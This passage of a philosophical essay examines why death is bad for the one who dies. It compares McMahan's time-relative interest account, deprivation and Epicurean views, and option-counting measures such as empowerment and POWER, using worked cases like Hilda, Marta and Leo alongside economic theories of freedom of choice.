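Millum solves this by judging both outcomes from the moment when the choice decides whether she lives. Judged from then, the disability accounts for 80 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10 DALYs, so saving her is better for her. McMahan gives a similar reply about a day-old infant whom a doctor can save, but who will then die of the same condition at about thirty-five. The later death will be worse than the earlier one would have been, because by then his interest in living will be strong. But the infant already has an interest in living, however weak, and he will never have a later interest that an early death would have served better.

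The discount matters again when the choice is between two babies. If a hospital has one dose of a drug that could save one newborn's life or another's sight, and blindness also makes each year half as good, preventing blindness averts 40 DALYs and preventing death averts only 20. Millum accepts this result but adds that the hospital might still favour the baby who would otherwise die, since she is worse off. The more heavily we discount a newborn's death, the milder the conditions that take priority over preventing it. With the weight of 0.05 used earlier, the death would count for only 4 DALYs, less than the 4.8 for a lifelong condition that reduced each year's value by 6 percent.

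### Adding interests from different times

Both present and future interests can matter, so we need a way to combine them. Adding them all up gives absurd results. Suppose a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old each lose ten equally good years by dying. If we count one interest in avoiding that death for each year they have already lived, the older person's total is about twice as large, only because he has lived longer.

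A more sensible rule counts a person's interest in an event only once, at its strongest. This usually gives the same result as Millum's rule, which judges a death by the person's interest at the time of death, because people normally have the closest ties to a future when it is about to begin. The two rules can differ in cases such as Broome's, where an earlier self might have a closer tie to the future than a later one.

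But neither way of counting can include interests a person will have only if she survives. In the Cure, the treated patient would have a strong interest at forty in living to eighty. If that interest counted fully in her decision at twenty, she would have a powerful reason to take the cure. The newborn would also develop strong interests if it lived, and counting them fully could make its death the worst again.

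McMahan therefore distinguishes dependent interests, which will exist only if we make a particular choice, from independent ones, which will exist whatever we choose. Dossena uses this distinction to answer a case by Luciano Cunha. Someone knows that within a year Alzheimer's disease will destroy all her psychological connections to her present self. She must also choose between a lesser pain before the disease and a much more severe pain after it. If the pains measure 10 and 40, and the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, her present interest in avoiding the lesser pain is 9.5 and her present interest in avoiding the greater one is only 2. On this account, she should apparently choose the greater pain.

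Dossena thinks the patient should choose the lesser pain, because she will later have an interest in avoiding suffering whichever she chooses. Knowing this gives her what Dossena calls an indirect self-interested reason to protect that interest, though perhaps a slightly weaker one than a direct reason. The proposal fits the case but weakens the idea that someone's present ties to her future determine how much she should care about it. If indirect reasons are nearly as strong as direct ones, those ties matter much less than the formula suggests, except when the choice is about whether she survives.

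### Injuries before birth

McKerlie raises this worry about a case McMahan discusses. Giving a fetus a drug that will severely harm it twenty years later seems clearly wrong, even though the fetus has almost no present interest in what happens then. McMahan explained the wrong by the adult's strong interest in avoiding the harm. He argued that abortion is different because it prevents any such interest from arising. McKerlie replies that once future interests count as well, McMahan's account will usually agree with the ordinary view that an individual's interests include everything good and bad in her future. The account was supposed to differ from that view by separating the fetus from its later life.

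McMahan has since found a deeper problem with his explanation. Suppose a pregnant woman refuses folic acid supplements and takes daily saunas despite knowing the risks, and as a result her daughter is born with spina bifida, a serious condition of the spine. Because of the condition, the daughter grows up with different friends, works in a different field, and has a different partner and children from those she would otherwise have had. Her strongest interests concern these people and activities. Even if her life without the condition would have been better, she may have no reason to regret the injury, since it led to almost everything she cares about.

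McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem. He can no longer explain the wrong by saying that the injury frustrates the daughter's later interests, because on balance her actual life may satisfy them better than an uninjured life would have. The ordinary view of interests easily explains the wrong by saying that the injury gave her a worse life. But that view also implies that killing a fetus harms it more than killing the same individual at any later age, which is the result McMahan set out to avoid.

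He now treats the injury as similar to creating a less fortunate person in place of a more fortunate one. In one of his examples, a woman injures her fetus and reduces its lifetime well-being from 1,300 to 1,000. Another woman chooses to implant an embryo that will have a life worth 1,000 instead of one that would have had a life worth 1,300. If the injury makes the first child's life completely different from the one it would have had, his account implies no significant moral difference between the two acts. He concedes that most people think the injury is worse, and concludes that creating the less fortunate person must be a more serious wrong than we usually think.

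This is a real drawback, because in the first case a particular child could have had a better life, and that seems to matter. McKerlie suggests a less drastic response. If a person's interests, as ordinarily understood, can override her preference for her actual life, perhaps her time-relative interests can too. But a defender of this response would need to explain why a better alternative life was in the daughter's interest when she had only weak ties to it.

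### Benefits that depend on survival

Nils Holtug argues that the account relies on "actualism", the view that future interests matter only if they will actually exist. McMahan rejects actualism because, when our choice determines which interests will exist, it gives no guidance in advance and tends to justify whatever we choose. He also accepts that some dependent interests matter. In a case he calls Suffering Now, doctors can save a fetus only by causing it a few weeks of moderate suffering, after which it will have some neutral years and then many happy ones. He suspects that most people would think the doctors should save it, although it has almost no present interest in happiness so far away.

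He therefore favours a version of the account on which benefits that depend on survival provide reasons, but weaker reasons than those that satisfy a present interest. This makes the case for saving newborns more plausible, but it also brings back some of what the weights removed. Suppose that the part of a lost good that present ties don't cover still counts at a fraction $d$ of its value. In the original comparison, the reasons to save the two patients are:

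$$\text{newborn: } 4 + 76d \qquad\qquad \text{adult: } 41.25 + 13.75d$$

If $d$ is 0.3, the adult has the stronger claim, by about 45 to 27, but the newborn's claim is stronger once $d$ exceeds about 0.6. How strongly the account favours the adult therefore depends on $d$, but McMahan gives no figure for it and the argument about identity doesn't determine one. This gap remains even though Holtug's charge of actualism fails.

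Tim Campbell has a different objection, which tests the account with three options:

| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex dies at | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben dies at | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Y seems better than X, because it gives Alex thirty years without making Ben worse off. Z seems better than Y on McMahan's account, because Alex's interest at thirty in living another forty years is much stronger than Ben's interest as a newborn in living to eighty. With the earlier weights, Alex's interest is 40 × 0.75 = 30 and Ben's is 80 × 0.05 = 4. But X seems better than Z, since each saves one newborn and Ben would live ten years longer in X than Alex would in Z, so the preferences form a cycle.

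McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* accepts the circle. If only Y and Z are available, Alex will reach thirty whatever we choose, so he will certainly have a strong interest in living longer. If we are comparing X with Y, our choice determines whether he ever has that interest. The value of extra years for Alex therefore depends on which options we are comparing. When all three are available, McMahan would choose Y, because it benefits both people and neither could reasonably complain. But without X he would choose Z, so adding X, which he wouldn't choose, changes his choice between Y and Z.

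His explanation shows that the reversal isn't arbitrary. The reversal will still trouble anyone who wants to use the account to rank health policies, because the ranking of two programmes could depend on whether a third, rejected programme was available.

### What a newborn can do

An option measure with a short horizon also ranks a newborn's death low. Suppose a newborn can bring about four distinguishable outcomes in the next minute, by crying, kicking, sucking or lying still, and an adult of twenty-five can bring about 1,024. The newborn's death removes 2 bits and the adult's removes 10. The time-relative interest account ranks the two deaths in the same order, but the option measure does so only because the newborn can do so little. A foal that can walk within hours of birth could score higher than the baby, regardless of its ties to its own future. The paralysed woman from the earlier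 example has strong ties to the happy years ahead of her, but her death would remove no bits.

With a long horizon, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the horizon is sixty years, and the baby and the adult will both die at eighty if nothing kills them sooner. The adult will be dead by the horizon whatever he does, so his death today removes no bits. The baby will be sixty, and if its choices by then could lead to 1,024 distinguishable outcomes, its death today removes 10 bits.

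## A future that would be mostly suffering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also tells a second version of Hilda's story, with her prospects reversed. She still dies painlessly at 25, but if she had lived, she would have fared badly for 25 years before having five good ones. Suppose each bad year would have been worth −6 units of welfare and each good year 2, and that her life up to 2008 was again worth 150. Then:

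$$W_{\text{comparison life}} = 150 + (25 \times -6) + (5 \times 2) = 10$$

$$\text{harm of the death} = 10 - 150 = -140$$

On the life comparative account, then, her death was good for her by 140 units, even though her longer life would still have been barely worth living, at 10 units in total. Whether her death was good or bad for her depends on whether the extra years would have lowered or raised that total, not on whether her life as a whole would have been worth living.

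### Why the sign changes

This verdict comes from the same subtraction that made Hilda's death bad in the happier version, so it isn't an exception added for hard cases. The only difference is that the years she misses now contain much more bad than good. Wareham compares the account to a see-saw, on which the value of dying rises as the value of living on falls. To keep death from ever counting as a benefit, we would need an extra rule that its harm can never fall below zero. We would then have to explain why a painless death can deprive someone of joys but not spare them pains, when an anaesthetic can do both.

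Hilda's death is good for her on balance, but it still deprives her of the five good years, worth 10 units. A friend who regrets that loss isn't making a mistake.

McClure reaches a similar verdict by strengthening his principle about futures, so that a future is bad for someone at a given moment if *and only if* a better one was open to her. He concludes that for a person whose life would only have got worse, living on would be bad and dying would not. Hilda's case is harder because her future ends well. McClure considers a rule on which every later part of an accessible future is also accessible. Under that rule, her five good years count as a future worth 10, which is better than an empty one, so her death would be bad for her after all. But she couldn't have reached 2033 without living through the years before it, so the comparison has to use complete futures that start at the moment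 of death.

Under the strengthened principle, dying was bad for Hilda if a treatment or a change in her circumstances could have made enough of those 25 years good, because a better future was then open to her. The example stipulates that she had no such future, which nobody aged 25 could know. Wareham, following McMahan, notes that in practice we can judge what someone would have had only from how similar lives tend to go.

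Some philosophers think a death can be bad for someone even when it deprives her of nothing good. David Benatar holds that death is bad partly because it destroys the person. Hilda's death would be good for her by 140 units if destruction counted for nothing, but it is good by only 90 if destruction counts for 50, and bad by 60 if it counts for 200. McClure objects that if someone died for an instant and then resumed a good life, the interruption would hardly seem bad for her. A defender of Benatar's view could reply that only permanent destruction matters, but she would still have to say how much it matters. Without a figure, we can't use the view to determine whether Hilda's death was good for her.

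### Which goods count, and when they come

The verdict also depends on what makes a year good or bad. Suppose the figures of −6 and 2 measure only the balance of pleasure and pain, which is all that matters to a hedonist. Hilda might have spent those thirty years writing novels and bringing up a daughter, both of which she very much wanted to do. On a desire theory, or an objective list that includes achievement and love, these would add to her welfare even in years of pain. If they were worth 4 units a year, they would add 120, and her death would still be good for her by 20. If they were worth 5, they would add 150, and her death would be bad for her by 10.

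McClure discusses a starving person whose life is and will remain awful, but who badly wants to be fed. He thinks that if satisfying desires contributes enough to well-being and her will to live is strong enough, food could raise her well-being above zero. He adds that even if dying were better for her, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to let her die, because his principle is only about what is good or bad for a person. A desire theory can also imply that a life is worse than its pain alone makes it, as each of those years would have been for Hilda if she had wanted them to be over.

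On the time-relative interest account, it also matters when the good years come. McMahan applies the account to harms as well as benefits, so the weights reduce Hilda's distant suffering along with her distant happiness. Suppose the strength of her ties to her future falls steadily from 1 at the time of her death to 0.4 thirty years later. The 25 bad years then have an average weight of 0.75 and the five good ones 0.45. The table also includes two variants in which each good year is worth 32. Positive figures mean that dying is bad for her.

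| Years missed, in order | Life comparative account | Time-relative interest account |
|---|---|---|
| 25 at −6, then 5 at 2 | −140 | −108 |
| 25 at −6, then 5 at 32 | 10 | −40.5 |
| 5 at 32, then 25 at −6 | 10 | 54.5 |

In the original case the two accounts agree that dying is good for Hilda. They disagree in the second row, where the good years slightly outweigh the bad ones but come last. This case resembles Broome's life with welfare of 1, −1 and 4, and McMahan could give the same answer, that the longer life would be better as a whole but at 25 Hilda's interest is in avoiding it. That is uncomfortable because at fifty, with the worst years over and 160 units just ahead, she would have a very strong interest in going on, though she will have that interest only if she survives. The accounts would agree again if the good years had at least 94 percent of the weight of the bad ones.

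A newborn with a terrible future is a harder case. Eighty years at −6 come to −480. With the weight of 0.05 used earlier for newborns, dying spares the baby only 24 weighted units, less than a quarter of what it spares Hilda. Few people would think the baby has so much less at stake. McMahan could reply that the baby will have strong interests in avoiding suffering if it lives. But those interests depend on its survival, as its interests in later happiness do, and he gives benefits of that kind less weight. He would need a reason to count dependent interests more heavily when life would frustrate them than when it would satisfy them.

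### The Epicurean and the person in agony

If Epicurus was right that death could not harm the happy Hilda, it cannot benefit the suffering Hilda either. He seems to have accepted this, since he criticizes people who flee death as the greatest of evils but at other times choose it as a relief. Some of his followers may have disagreed. In Cicero's account of Epicureanism, a person in unbearable pain may leave life calmly, as one leaves a theatre.

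Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead?*, defends the strict version. He argues that getting rid of a toothache is good for the sufferer, but death removes the sufferer along with the toothache, so nobody is left to feel better. Following Christopher Cowley, he adds that non-existence has no value at all for the person who dies, not even a neutral value that could be compared with that of a painful condition.

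A defender of the deprivation account can agree, since her subtraction gives no value to being dead. Pavelich also concedes that it can be rational to choose a shorter life with less suffering over a longer one with more, since both are lives the person would live. He denies that this reasoning extends to the limiting case, where the choice is between more life and none, but the concession is hard to confine to choices between lives.

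Suppose Hilda's alternative to the thirty years is one more day, worth 0, followed by a painless death. Pavelich can say that the single day is the better choice. But the day contributes nothing, so the whole advantage of 140 units comes from missing the thirty years. If missing them counts in her favour when she has a day left, it is unclear why it should stop counting when she has none. Pavelich could answer that the extra day gives her a life to compare, but the 25 years she has already lived also give her one.

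Pavelich also has to explain mercy killing. During the Falklands War, a British medic shot an Argentine soldier who was burning to death and could not be rescued. Pavelich accepts that this was probably good, but says it was good in itself, because it removed suffering from the world, and not good *for the soldier*. He suggests that in agony that extreme, the suffering has eclipsed the person. He admits that this explanation may be mistaken. Even if it is right about the soldier, it doesn't apply to Hilda, who could think and make plans throughout her bad years. And if she learned what those years would be like, she would have a reason for concern that a stranger lacks, because the pain would be hers, and an appeal to the amount of suffering in the world doesn't account for that reason.

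McMahan gave a stronger reply in 1988. He rejected Epicurus's argument but offered a fallback for anyone who accepts it. Living on can be good or bad for a person, because she will be there to enjoy or suffer it. So the Epicurean can say that thirty more years would be bad for Hilda, and that this gives her a reason to avoid them, while denying that death would benefit her. McMahan calls such a death "quasi-impersonally good", meaning that it is good because it prevents something that would have been bad for a particular person.

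This requires the Epicurean to give up the idea that whenever one outcome is bad for someone, the alternative must be better for her. McMahan thinks the idea holds when the person exists in both outcomes, but sees no reason to extend it to cases where she exists in only one. For example, being brought into existence with a miserable life can be bad for someone, even though never existing would not have been better for her.

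The reply does explain how Hilda can have a reason of her own to avoid the pain, without treating death as a benefit. But her future is mixed, so the Epicurean has to weigh the five good years against the 25 bad ones, and the natural way to do this gives −140 again. By the same reasoning, the happier Hilda had an equally self-interested reason to want to live, because 30 more years would have been good for her by 180 units. McMahan himself concludes that fear of death is no longer irrational once the Epicurean adopts the reply, even though the Epicurean argument was supposed to free people from that fear.

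An Epicurean might try to keep the consolation by saying that future pain gives us reasons but missed pleasure does not. In the happier case that would be disastrous, because the five bad years, worth −20, would count in favour of dying, and the 200 units of good life before them would count for nothing. If she counts both the good and the bad years, she will give Hilda the advice that follows from the deprivation account. Some philosophers think the only remaining disagreement is then about the words "good for" and "bad for".

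### No living state scores below death

The option-loss account cannot deliver this verdict at all. Write $E(x)$ for a person's empowerment in some living state $x$, and $E(d)$ for her empowerment when dead, with death as an absorbing state. Then:

$$E(x) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) \geq 0 = E(d)$$

The inequality holds because mutual information is never negative. On average, knowing what someone did cannot make the outcome harder to predict. For empowerment, the inequality also follows from the formula, which takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including always taking the same one. If the action is always the same, it carries no information about the outcome, so the mutual information is 0 and the maximum cannot be lower.

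A dead agent's empowerment is 0, the lowest possible value, so no living state can score below death. A living state in which the agent controls nothing can score the same.

Chance, averaging over possible states, and adding up scores over time don't change the result, because numbers that are never negative cannot average or sum to less than zero. Jung and colleagues note that when positions and speeds vary continuously, the individual entropies in the formula can be negative, but the difference between them cannot. A controller may accept a risk of death in exchange for more options, but it never prefers certain death.

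Pain plays no part in this proof because the formula uses only the probability of each outcome given each action. If Hilda could reach eight states just before she died, the two versions of her story compare as follows:

| Measure of the harm | 25 good years, then 5 bad | 25 bad years, then 5 good |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurean view | 0 | 0 |
| Life comparative account | 180 units | −140 units |
| Option-loss account | 3 bits | 3 bits |

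Suffering affects the score only through its effect on control. If pain keeps Hilda from using one arm and cuts her reachable states from eight to four, she loses 1 bit. If equally severe pain leaves all eight states reachable, her score doesn't change. A drug that ended the pain but dulled her senses, so that she could distinguish only four outcomes, would lower her score by 1 bit however much pain it relieved. Pain that a person can control may even raise the score. Suppose a contented woman with eight reachable states is given a switch that causes her severe pain, and she can combine either setting with any of those states. She can now bring about sixteen outcomes that she can tell apart, so she gains 1 bit.

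A defender of the formula could point out that severe suffering usually reduces what people can do, which would bring Hilda's score closer to 0 but never below it. A designer might welcome this limit in an assistant that has to respond to self-harm, since the formula gives it no reason to treat a death as a remedy. But as an account of why death is bad, the formula rules out any death being good for the person who dies.

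### Subtracting suffering

The most direct repair is to subtract suffering from the score. (Both repairs considered here are worked out from the definition of empowerment and do not come from the papers about it.)

$$\text{score} = E - \lambda D$$

$D$ is the amount of suffering, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how many bits one unit of suffering cancels. In a bad year, Hilda has 3 bits and 6 units of suffering, so her score falls below the score for death once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. Someone has to choose $\lambda$ by deciding how bad suffering is compared with a loss of control, because information theory doesn't supply a value.

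Subtracting suffering alone also has an absurd result. The woman who is completely paralysed but content has 0 bits, so a slight itch makes her score negative, and the repaired formula ranks her death above a life that she enjoys. To prevent this, the formula has to count her enjoyment as well, which means replacing $-D$ with her welfare, $W$.

It also has to look further ahead than the present year, or it will miss the good years at the end of Hilda's life. If she keeps 3 bits throughout, the total for the thirty years is:

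$$25(3 - 6\lambda) + 5(3 + 2\lambda) = 90 - 140\lambda$$

Death now scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.64, because the objective again includes the deprivation account's figure of −140, alongside a bonus of 90 bits for options. If Hilda's options matter because they help her to live well, her welfare already includes that benefit and the bonus counts it twice. If they matter in themselves, freedom is on an objective list of what is good for her. In either case, whether her death is good for her depends on a theory of welfare, which the option-loss account was meant to do without.

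### Counting death among the options

Another fix leaves welfare out of the formula and counts death as one of the outcomes a person can choose. The maze agent beside the cliff already has this extra outcome. If a person can reach $N$ living states, adding death raises her empowerment from $\log_2 N$ to $\log_2(N+1)$.

| Living states within reach | Without the choice | With the choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
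| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.001 | 0.001 |

Many people care about having a say in how their lives end, and the repair captures that. But the gain depends only on how many other options the person has. With eight other states in reach, the choice adds 0.17 bits whether she is in agony or perfectly happy. If she dies, her score falls from 3.17 bits to 0, the lowest possible score, even in the case that was supposed to make the choice valuable.

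A deprivation account instead values the choice for the bad future it could spare Hilda. Suppose she has an even chance of facing either future. Without the choice, her prospects are worth (180 − 140) / 2 = 20 units on average. If she could choose after learning for certain which future awaited her, she would live on in the good case and avoid the bad one, which would raise the average to 180 / 2 = 90. The choice is worth 70 units to her, and all of that value comes from the case in which she would use it.

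A defender of the repair could measure empowerment only up to the moment of choice and ignore the zero that follows. Hilda would then have 3.17 bits whether she lived or died. But the account would no longer rank either outcome above the other, so it would not imply that death was bad for her even in the version where she had 25 good years left.

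## A good life with few choices and a poor life with many

Options and welfare can come apart even when nobody suffers. Suppose Marta has only one activity open to her, restoring the organ in a remote church, and each year of it is worth 10 units of welfare. Leo can choose among eight pastimes but has time for only one, and whichever he picks is worth 2 units a year. Both would have lived another twenty years. If a model treats each activity as one reachable state and leaves out everything else in their days, their deaths cost them the following:

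| | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost per year | 10 units | 2 units |
| Welfare lost over twenty years | 200 units | 40 units |
| Empowerment lost | 0 bits | 3 bits |

On the life comparative account, Marta's death is five times as bad as Leo's. The time-relative interest account also ranks hers as worse, unless her ties to her future are less than a fifth as strong as his. The option-loss account ranks Leo's death as worse and doesn't count Marta's as bad for her, because she has only one reachable state whether she lives or dies.

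Economists have long debated how much a set of options is worth to the person who will choose from it. Some judge the set only by its best option and others only by the number of options. This difference explains why the accounts of death disagree about Marta and Leo.

### The best option and the rest

In standard economic theory, a set of options is as valuable as its best member. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010), a survey of ways to measure freedom of choice, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On the standard view, she is equally well placed whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of many attractive ones, since she will become an engineer in either case. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen 1987) points out that, on this theory, a shopper would be exactly as well off if everything disappeared from the shops except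 the goods she was going to buy.

By this standard, Marta's set is worth 10 a year and Leo's is worth 2. Leo could lose seven of his pastimes and be no worse off. A deprivation account gives the same figures because it too counts the good a person would have had. An activity she would have turned down therefore adds nothing to her loss.

### Not knowing what you will want

Jill's other careers may be worth something to her if she isn't sure she will still prefer engineering when she chooses. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. He assumed that such a person never prefers part of a set to the whole set. He also allowed that she might strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. She would have no reason to do so if only the best option counted, because one of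 the two sets already contains it.

Kreps showed that, given one further condition, someone with these preferences ranks sets as if she were adding up the value of their best member under each of several tastes she might later have. Foster describes a version by the economist Kenneth Arrow that gives each taste a probability:

$$\text{value of } A = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options, $p_s$ is the probability that the person will turn out to have taste $s$, and $u_s(x)$ is what option $x$ would be worth to her if she had that taste.

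Suppose that each year only one of Leo's pastimes appeals to him and he can't predict which. That one is worth 2 units of welfare and the others are worth nothing. With all eight available he still gets 2 units a year, but with only one he would average 0.25, so seven-eighths of his welfare now depends on having the other seven.

Marta is more exposed to a change of taste because she has nothing else to turn to. If the organ appeals to her with probability $p$ in any given year, and is worth nothing to her in other years, she averages $10p$ units. Leo averages 2 units, so his death is the greater loss only if $p$ is below 0.2, meaning that Marta would be bored with her work more than four years in five.

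People who are unsure what they will want also benefit more from variety than from a larger number of options. Foster imagines a film fan, Kamala, who on some nights wants plenty of dancing and no fighting, and on others the reverse. She is better off choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than between two films that fall in between, even though she has two options either way.

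### Three assumptions that lead to counting

A person might value freedom of choice for its own sake, whatever it leads to. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing sets by the freedom they offer. In plain terms:

1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
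3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they force us to rank sets by how many options they contain. By axiom 1, the organ alone ties with chess alone, one of Leo's pastimes. If we add pottery, another of his pastimes, to both, axiom 3 implies that the organ and pottery tie with chess and pottery. Pottery alone also ties with cycling alone, a third pastime of his, so adding chess to both shows that chess and pottery tie with chess and cycling. The organ and pottery therefore tie with chess and cycling, and the same steps work for any two pairs. Axiom 2 then puts every pair above every single option. Repeating the argument for larger sets shows that sets of equal size always tie and a larger set always offers more freedom, so Leo has more freedom than Marta.

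Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". To find out which axiom is responsible, Foster weakens the other two. He lets an extra option leave freedom unchanged, and he no longer requires a ranking to stay the same when an option is removed. This leaves only three kinds of ranking: counting, counting up to some maximum, and treating all sets as equal. None of them can place Marta's set above Leo's, because under axiom 1 the organ alone offers exactly as much freedom as Leo's pottery alone.

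This is plausible as a claim about freedom, since a person with one option has no choice to make, but not as a claim about what someone loses by dying. A person who can only restore the organ loses five times as much welfare by dying as one who can only make pots. Sen warns against confusing how much freedom a person has with how important that freedom is to her well-being. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is about how much freedom she has. The option-loss account also needs the premise that losing freedom is all that is bad about dying, which the theorem does not support.

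### Great options and dismal ones

Sen objects that even a measure of freedom should depend on what the options are like. In an example that Foster adapts from him, one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. If freedom is measured by counting options, the two sets offer equal freedom, although a person would prefer any option in the first set to any in the second, whatever her tastes turned out to be.

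Foster's own proposal, which he calls effective freedom, ranks one set of options above another if, under every taste the person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best, and under at least one taste it is better. A single great option therefore ranks above all three dismal ones. If restoring the organ would be better than any of Leo's pastimes under every taste that Marta or Leo might develop, her one option offers more effective freedom than his eight. If chess would be better than restoring the organ under some of those tastes, and restoring the organ better than every pastime under others, the proposal doesn't rank the two sets.

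Sen takes a similar approach to economic development, judging a freedom by what it allows people to do. In 1984, income per head in South Africa was about seven times that in China, so the average South African could afford a much wider range of goods. But life expectancy at birth was 54 years in South Africa and 69 in China. Sen calls the ability to avoid premature death "a momentous capability". On this view, a long life is itself one of the valuable things people can be free to have, and it can matter for reasons other than the number of choices it contains.

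Some economists have tried to account for both the quality and the number of options. Foster reports three rankings that Walter Bossert studied with Pattanaik and Xu. One compares the best options and uses the number of options only to break ties, which puts Marta's set first. Another compares the numbers first, which puts Leo's set first. The third is more cautious and leaves two sets unranked when one has the better top option and the other has more options, as is the case here.

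Averaging quality and number always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how we measure quality. One method that Foster describes scores an option by how many activities it equals or beats. Marta's work equals or beats all nine activities in this example, and she has one option, so her average is 5. Each of Leo's pastimes equals or beats eight, and he has eight options, so his average is 8. Leo scores higher because the method uses only the order of the activities, so the difference between 10 units and 2 counts as only one place in the ranking.

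### Where empowerment and POWER fall

Empowerment is close to the counting end of this range. Without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks sets in the same order as the count does. The rankings can differ when we average over uncertain outcomes. An even chance of having one activity or 64 gives an average of 32.5 activities but only 3 bits. Leo's certain eight activities also give 3 bits, so the two tie on expected empowerment, although the gamble has a higher expected number of activities.

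Anyone who counts options also has to decide how different two options must be to count separately. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compared simple counting with rankings that depend on how widely the options in a set differ. Empowerment counts outcomes separately as long as the agent can tell them apart, so Leo would still have 3 bits if his eight pastimes were eight slightly different crossword books.

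POWER, another measure from AI research, can fall anywhere between the two ends. Alexander Turner and co-authors devised it to study why agents with very different goals might all tend to keep their options open. Apart from its treatment of time, it has the same form as Arrow's average. It takes the best value the agent could attain under each of many possible goals and averages those values.

Suppose that under a randomly chosen goal, each activity has a value between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely and each activity's value independent of the others. The expected value of the best of $k$ activities is then:

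$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

Marta's single activity gives her a POWER score of 0.5, and Leo's eight give him about 0.89. If we also give being dead a random value between 0 and 1, a dead agent scores 0.5. Death then leaves Marta's score unchanged and lowers Leo's by 0.39, so Leo loses more, as he does on the option-loss account. But the effect of extra options on POWER shrinks quickly. Going from eight options to sixteen raises Leo's POWER by only 0.05, whereas it raises his empowerment by one bit.

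Foster observes that Arrow's average can reduce to counting when every possible preference is equally likely, and that it reduces to the value of the best option when one preference is certain. The same is true of POWER. If we average only over goals under which restoring the organ is worth 10 and each pastime is worth 2, Marta scores 10 and Leo scores 2. Which death ranks as worse therefore depends on which goals the designer includes and how likely each one is.

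### When the two losses agree

If every option were worth the same to everyone and two people would have lived equally long, deprivation and option loss could not rank their deaths in opposite orders. But option loss could still rank one death as worse when deprivation ranked them equally. Someone with eight options worth 2 each would lose as much welfare by dying as someone with two such options, but would lose 3 bits instead of 1.

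Counting a person's options and valuing her best one will rank every pair of deaths in the same order only if the value of the best option rises with the number of options, and in the same way for everyone. This is a reasonable assumption on average when all the options come from the same pool. If activities had random values between 0 and 10, the best of eight would be worth about 8.9 on average, compared with 5 for a single one. Salge and colleagues make a comparison of this general kind with their corkscrew, which gives its owner one more thing to do and leaves the rest of her life unchanged. This reasoning doesn't apply to Marta and Leo, because their activities don't come from the same pool.

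For the two accounts to agree on *how much* worse one death is than another, each doubling of the number of options would also have to add the same amount of welfare. A life with a single option would have to be worth nothing, because death removes 0 bits from it.

The person also has to choose well. Suppose that one of Leo's pastimes is worth 10 units a year and the other seven are worth 2. If he always picks the best one, his death deprives him of 10 units a year. If he is careless and picks each equally often, it deprives him of only 3. He has 3 bits in both cases because the formula measures what he could do, not what he will do. Foster notes that adding a worse-than-average option worsens a person's prospects when the selection is left to chance, as it is if Leo chooses at random.

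People who know they will choose badly may want fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in advance. Suppose that Leo's eight pastimes are all worth 2 again, but a casino opens nearby. A year of gambling is worth −4 to him, and he will give in to it every other year. His average welfare falls from 2 to −1, so on a deprivation account dying would now spare him 1 unit a year. His empowerment rises from 3 bits to 3.17, so on the option-loss account his death would be slightly worse than before.

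### The case for counting options

A defender of the option-loss account can say that Marta's case is misleading because the value of each activity is given in it. In real life, nobody can directly observe that a year of organ restoration is worth 10. Heitzig and Potham leave people's actual goals out of their measure of power for similar reasons. They argue that human goals change and that an observer cannot reliably identify them or predict them with certainty. A model of which actions lead to which states can be built without predicting anyone's happiness.

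Counting options is reasonable when we know nothing else. An observer who thinks that any activity is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 should expect Leo's best pastime to be worth about 8.9 and Marta's work about 5, and so should guess that Leo has more to lose. If the observer then learns that Marta's work is worth at least 9, its expected value rises to 9.5, and the observer should guess that Marta has more to lose. The number of options was useful only as evidence about welfare, and the observer now has better evidence. The option-loss account says that Leo loses more even when we know both values exactly, so our ignorance can't make it true. Counting options also still requires some forecasting, because someone has to predict what each person would be able to do.

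Counting options also avoids tying a person's good to what she wants at the moment, but so do Arrow's average and a deprivation account that values each lost year by the tastes she would have had in that year. Marta may love the organ at thirty and be sick of it at fifty, and a measure based on fixed tastes would miss how badly placed she would then be. If she lost all interest after ten years, her death would deprive her of 100 units instead of 200, still well above Leo's 40. And if she were certain never to tire of the work, she would have no changing aims to respect, yet on the option-loss account she would still lose nothing by dying.

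The remaining argument is that choosing is valuable in itself. Sen defends this by contrasting someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could have eaten. If the food disappeared, he would still go without eating, but he would lose something that mattered to him because he could no longer fast. This is a strong objection to valuing a set of options only by its best member. Sen suggests either treating choice as one valuable activity among others, or describing each thing a person does together with the alternatives they rejected, so that choosing not to eat is a different achievement from merely not eating.

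Sen's contrast gives less support to counting options. The man's hunger counts as a fast because he has one particular alternative, a proper meal. Eight more ways to go hungry would give him eight more options without making his fast any more meaningful.

Sen also gives an example that could cast doubt on the figure of 10. He might choose *The Times* over other newspapers but no longer want to read it if the government banned the others. Marta might similarly enjoy her work less because nothing else is open to her. We can suppose that the figure of 10 already includes this loss, and that the work would be worth 14 if she had chosen it freely. She still loses five times as much welfare by dying as Leo does.

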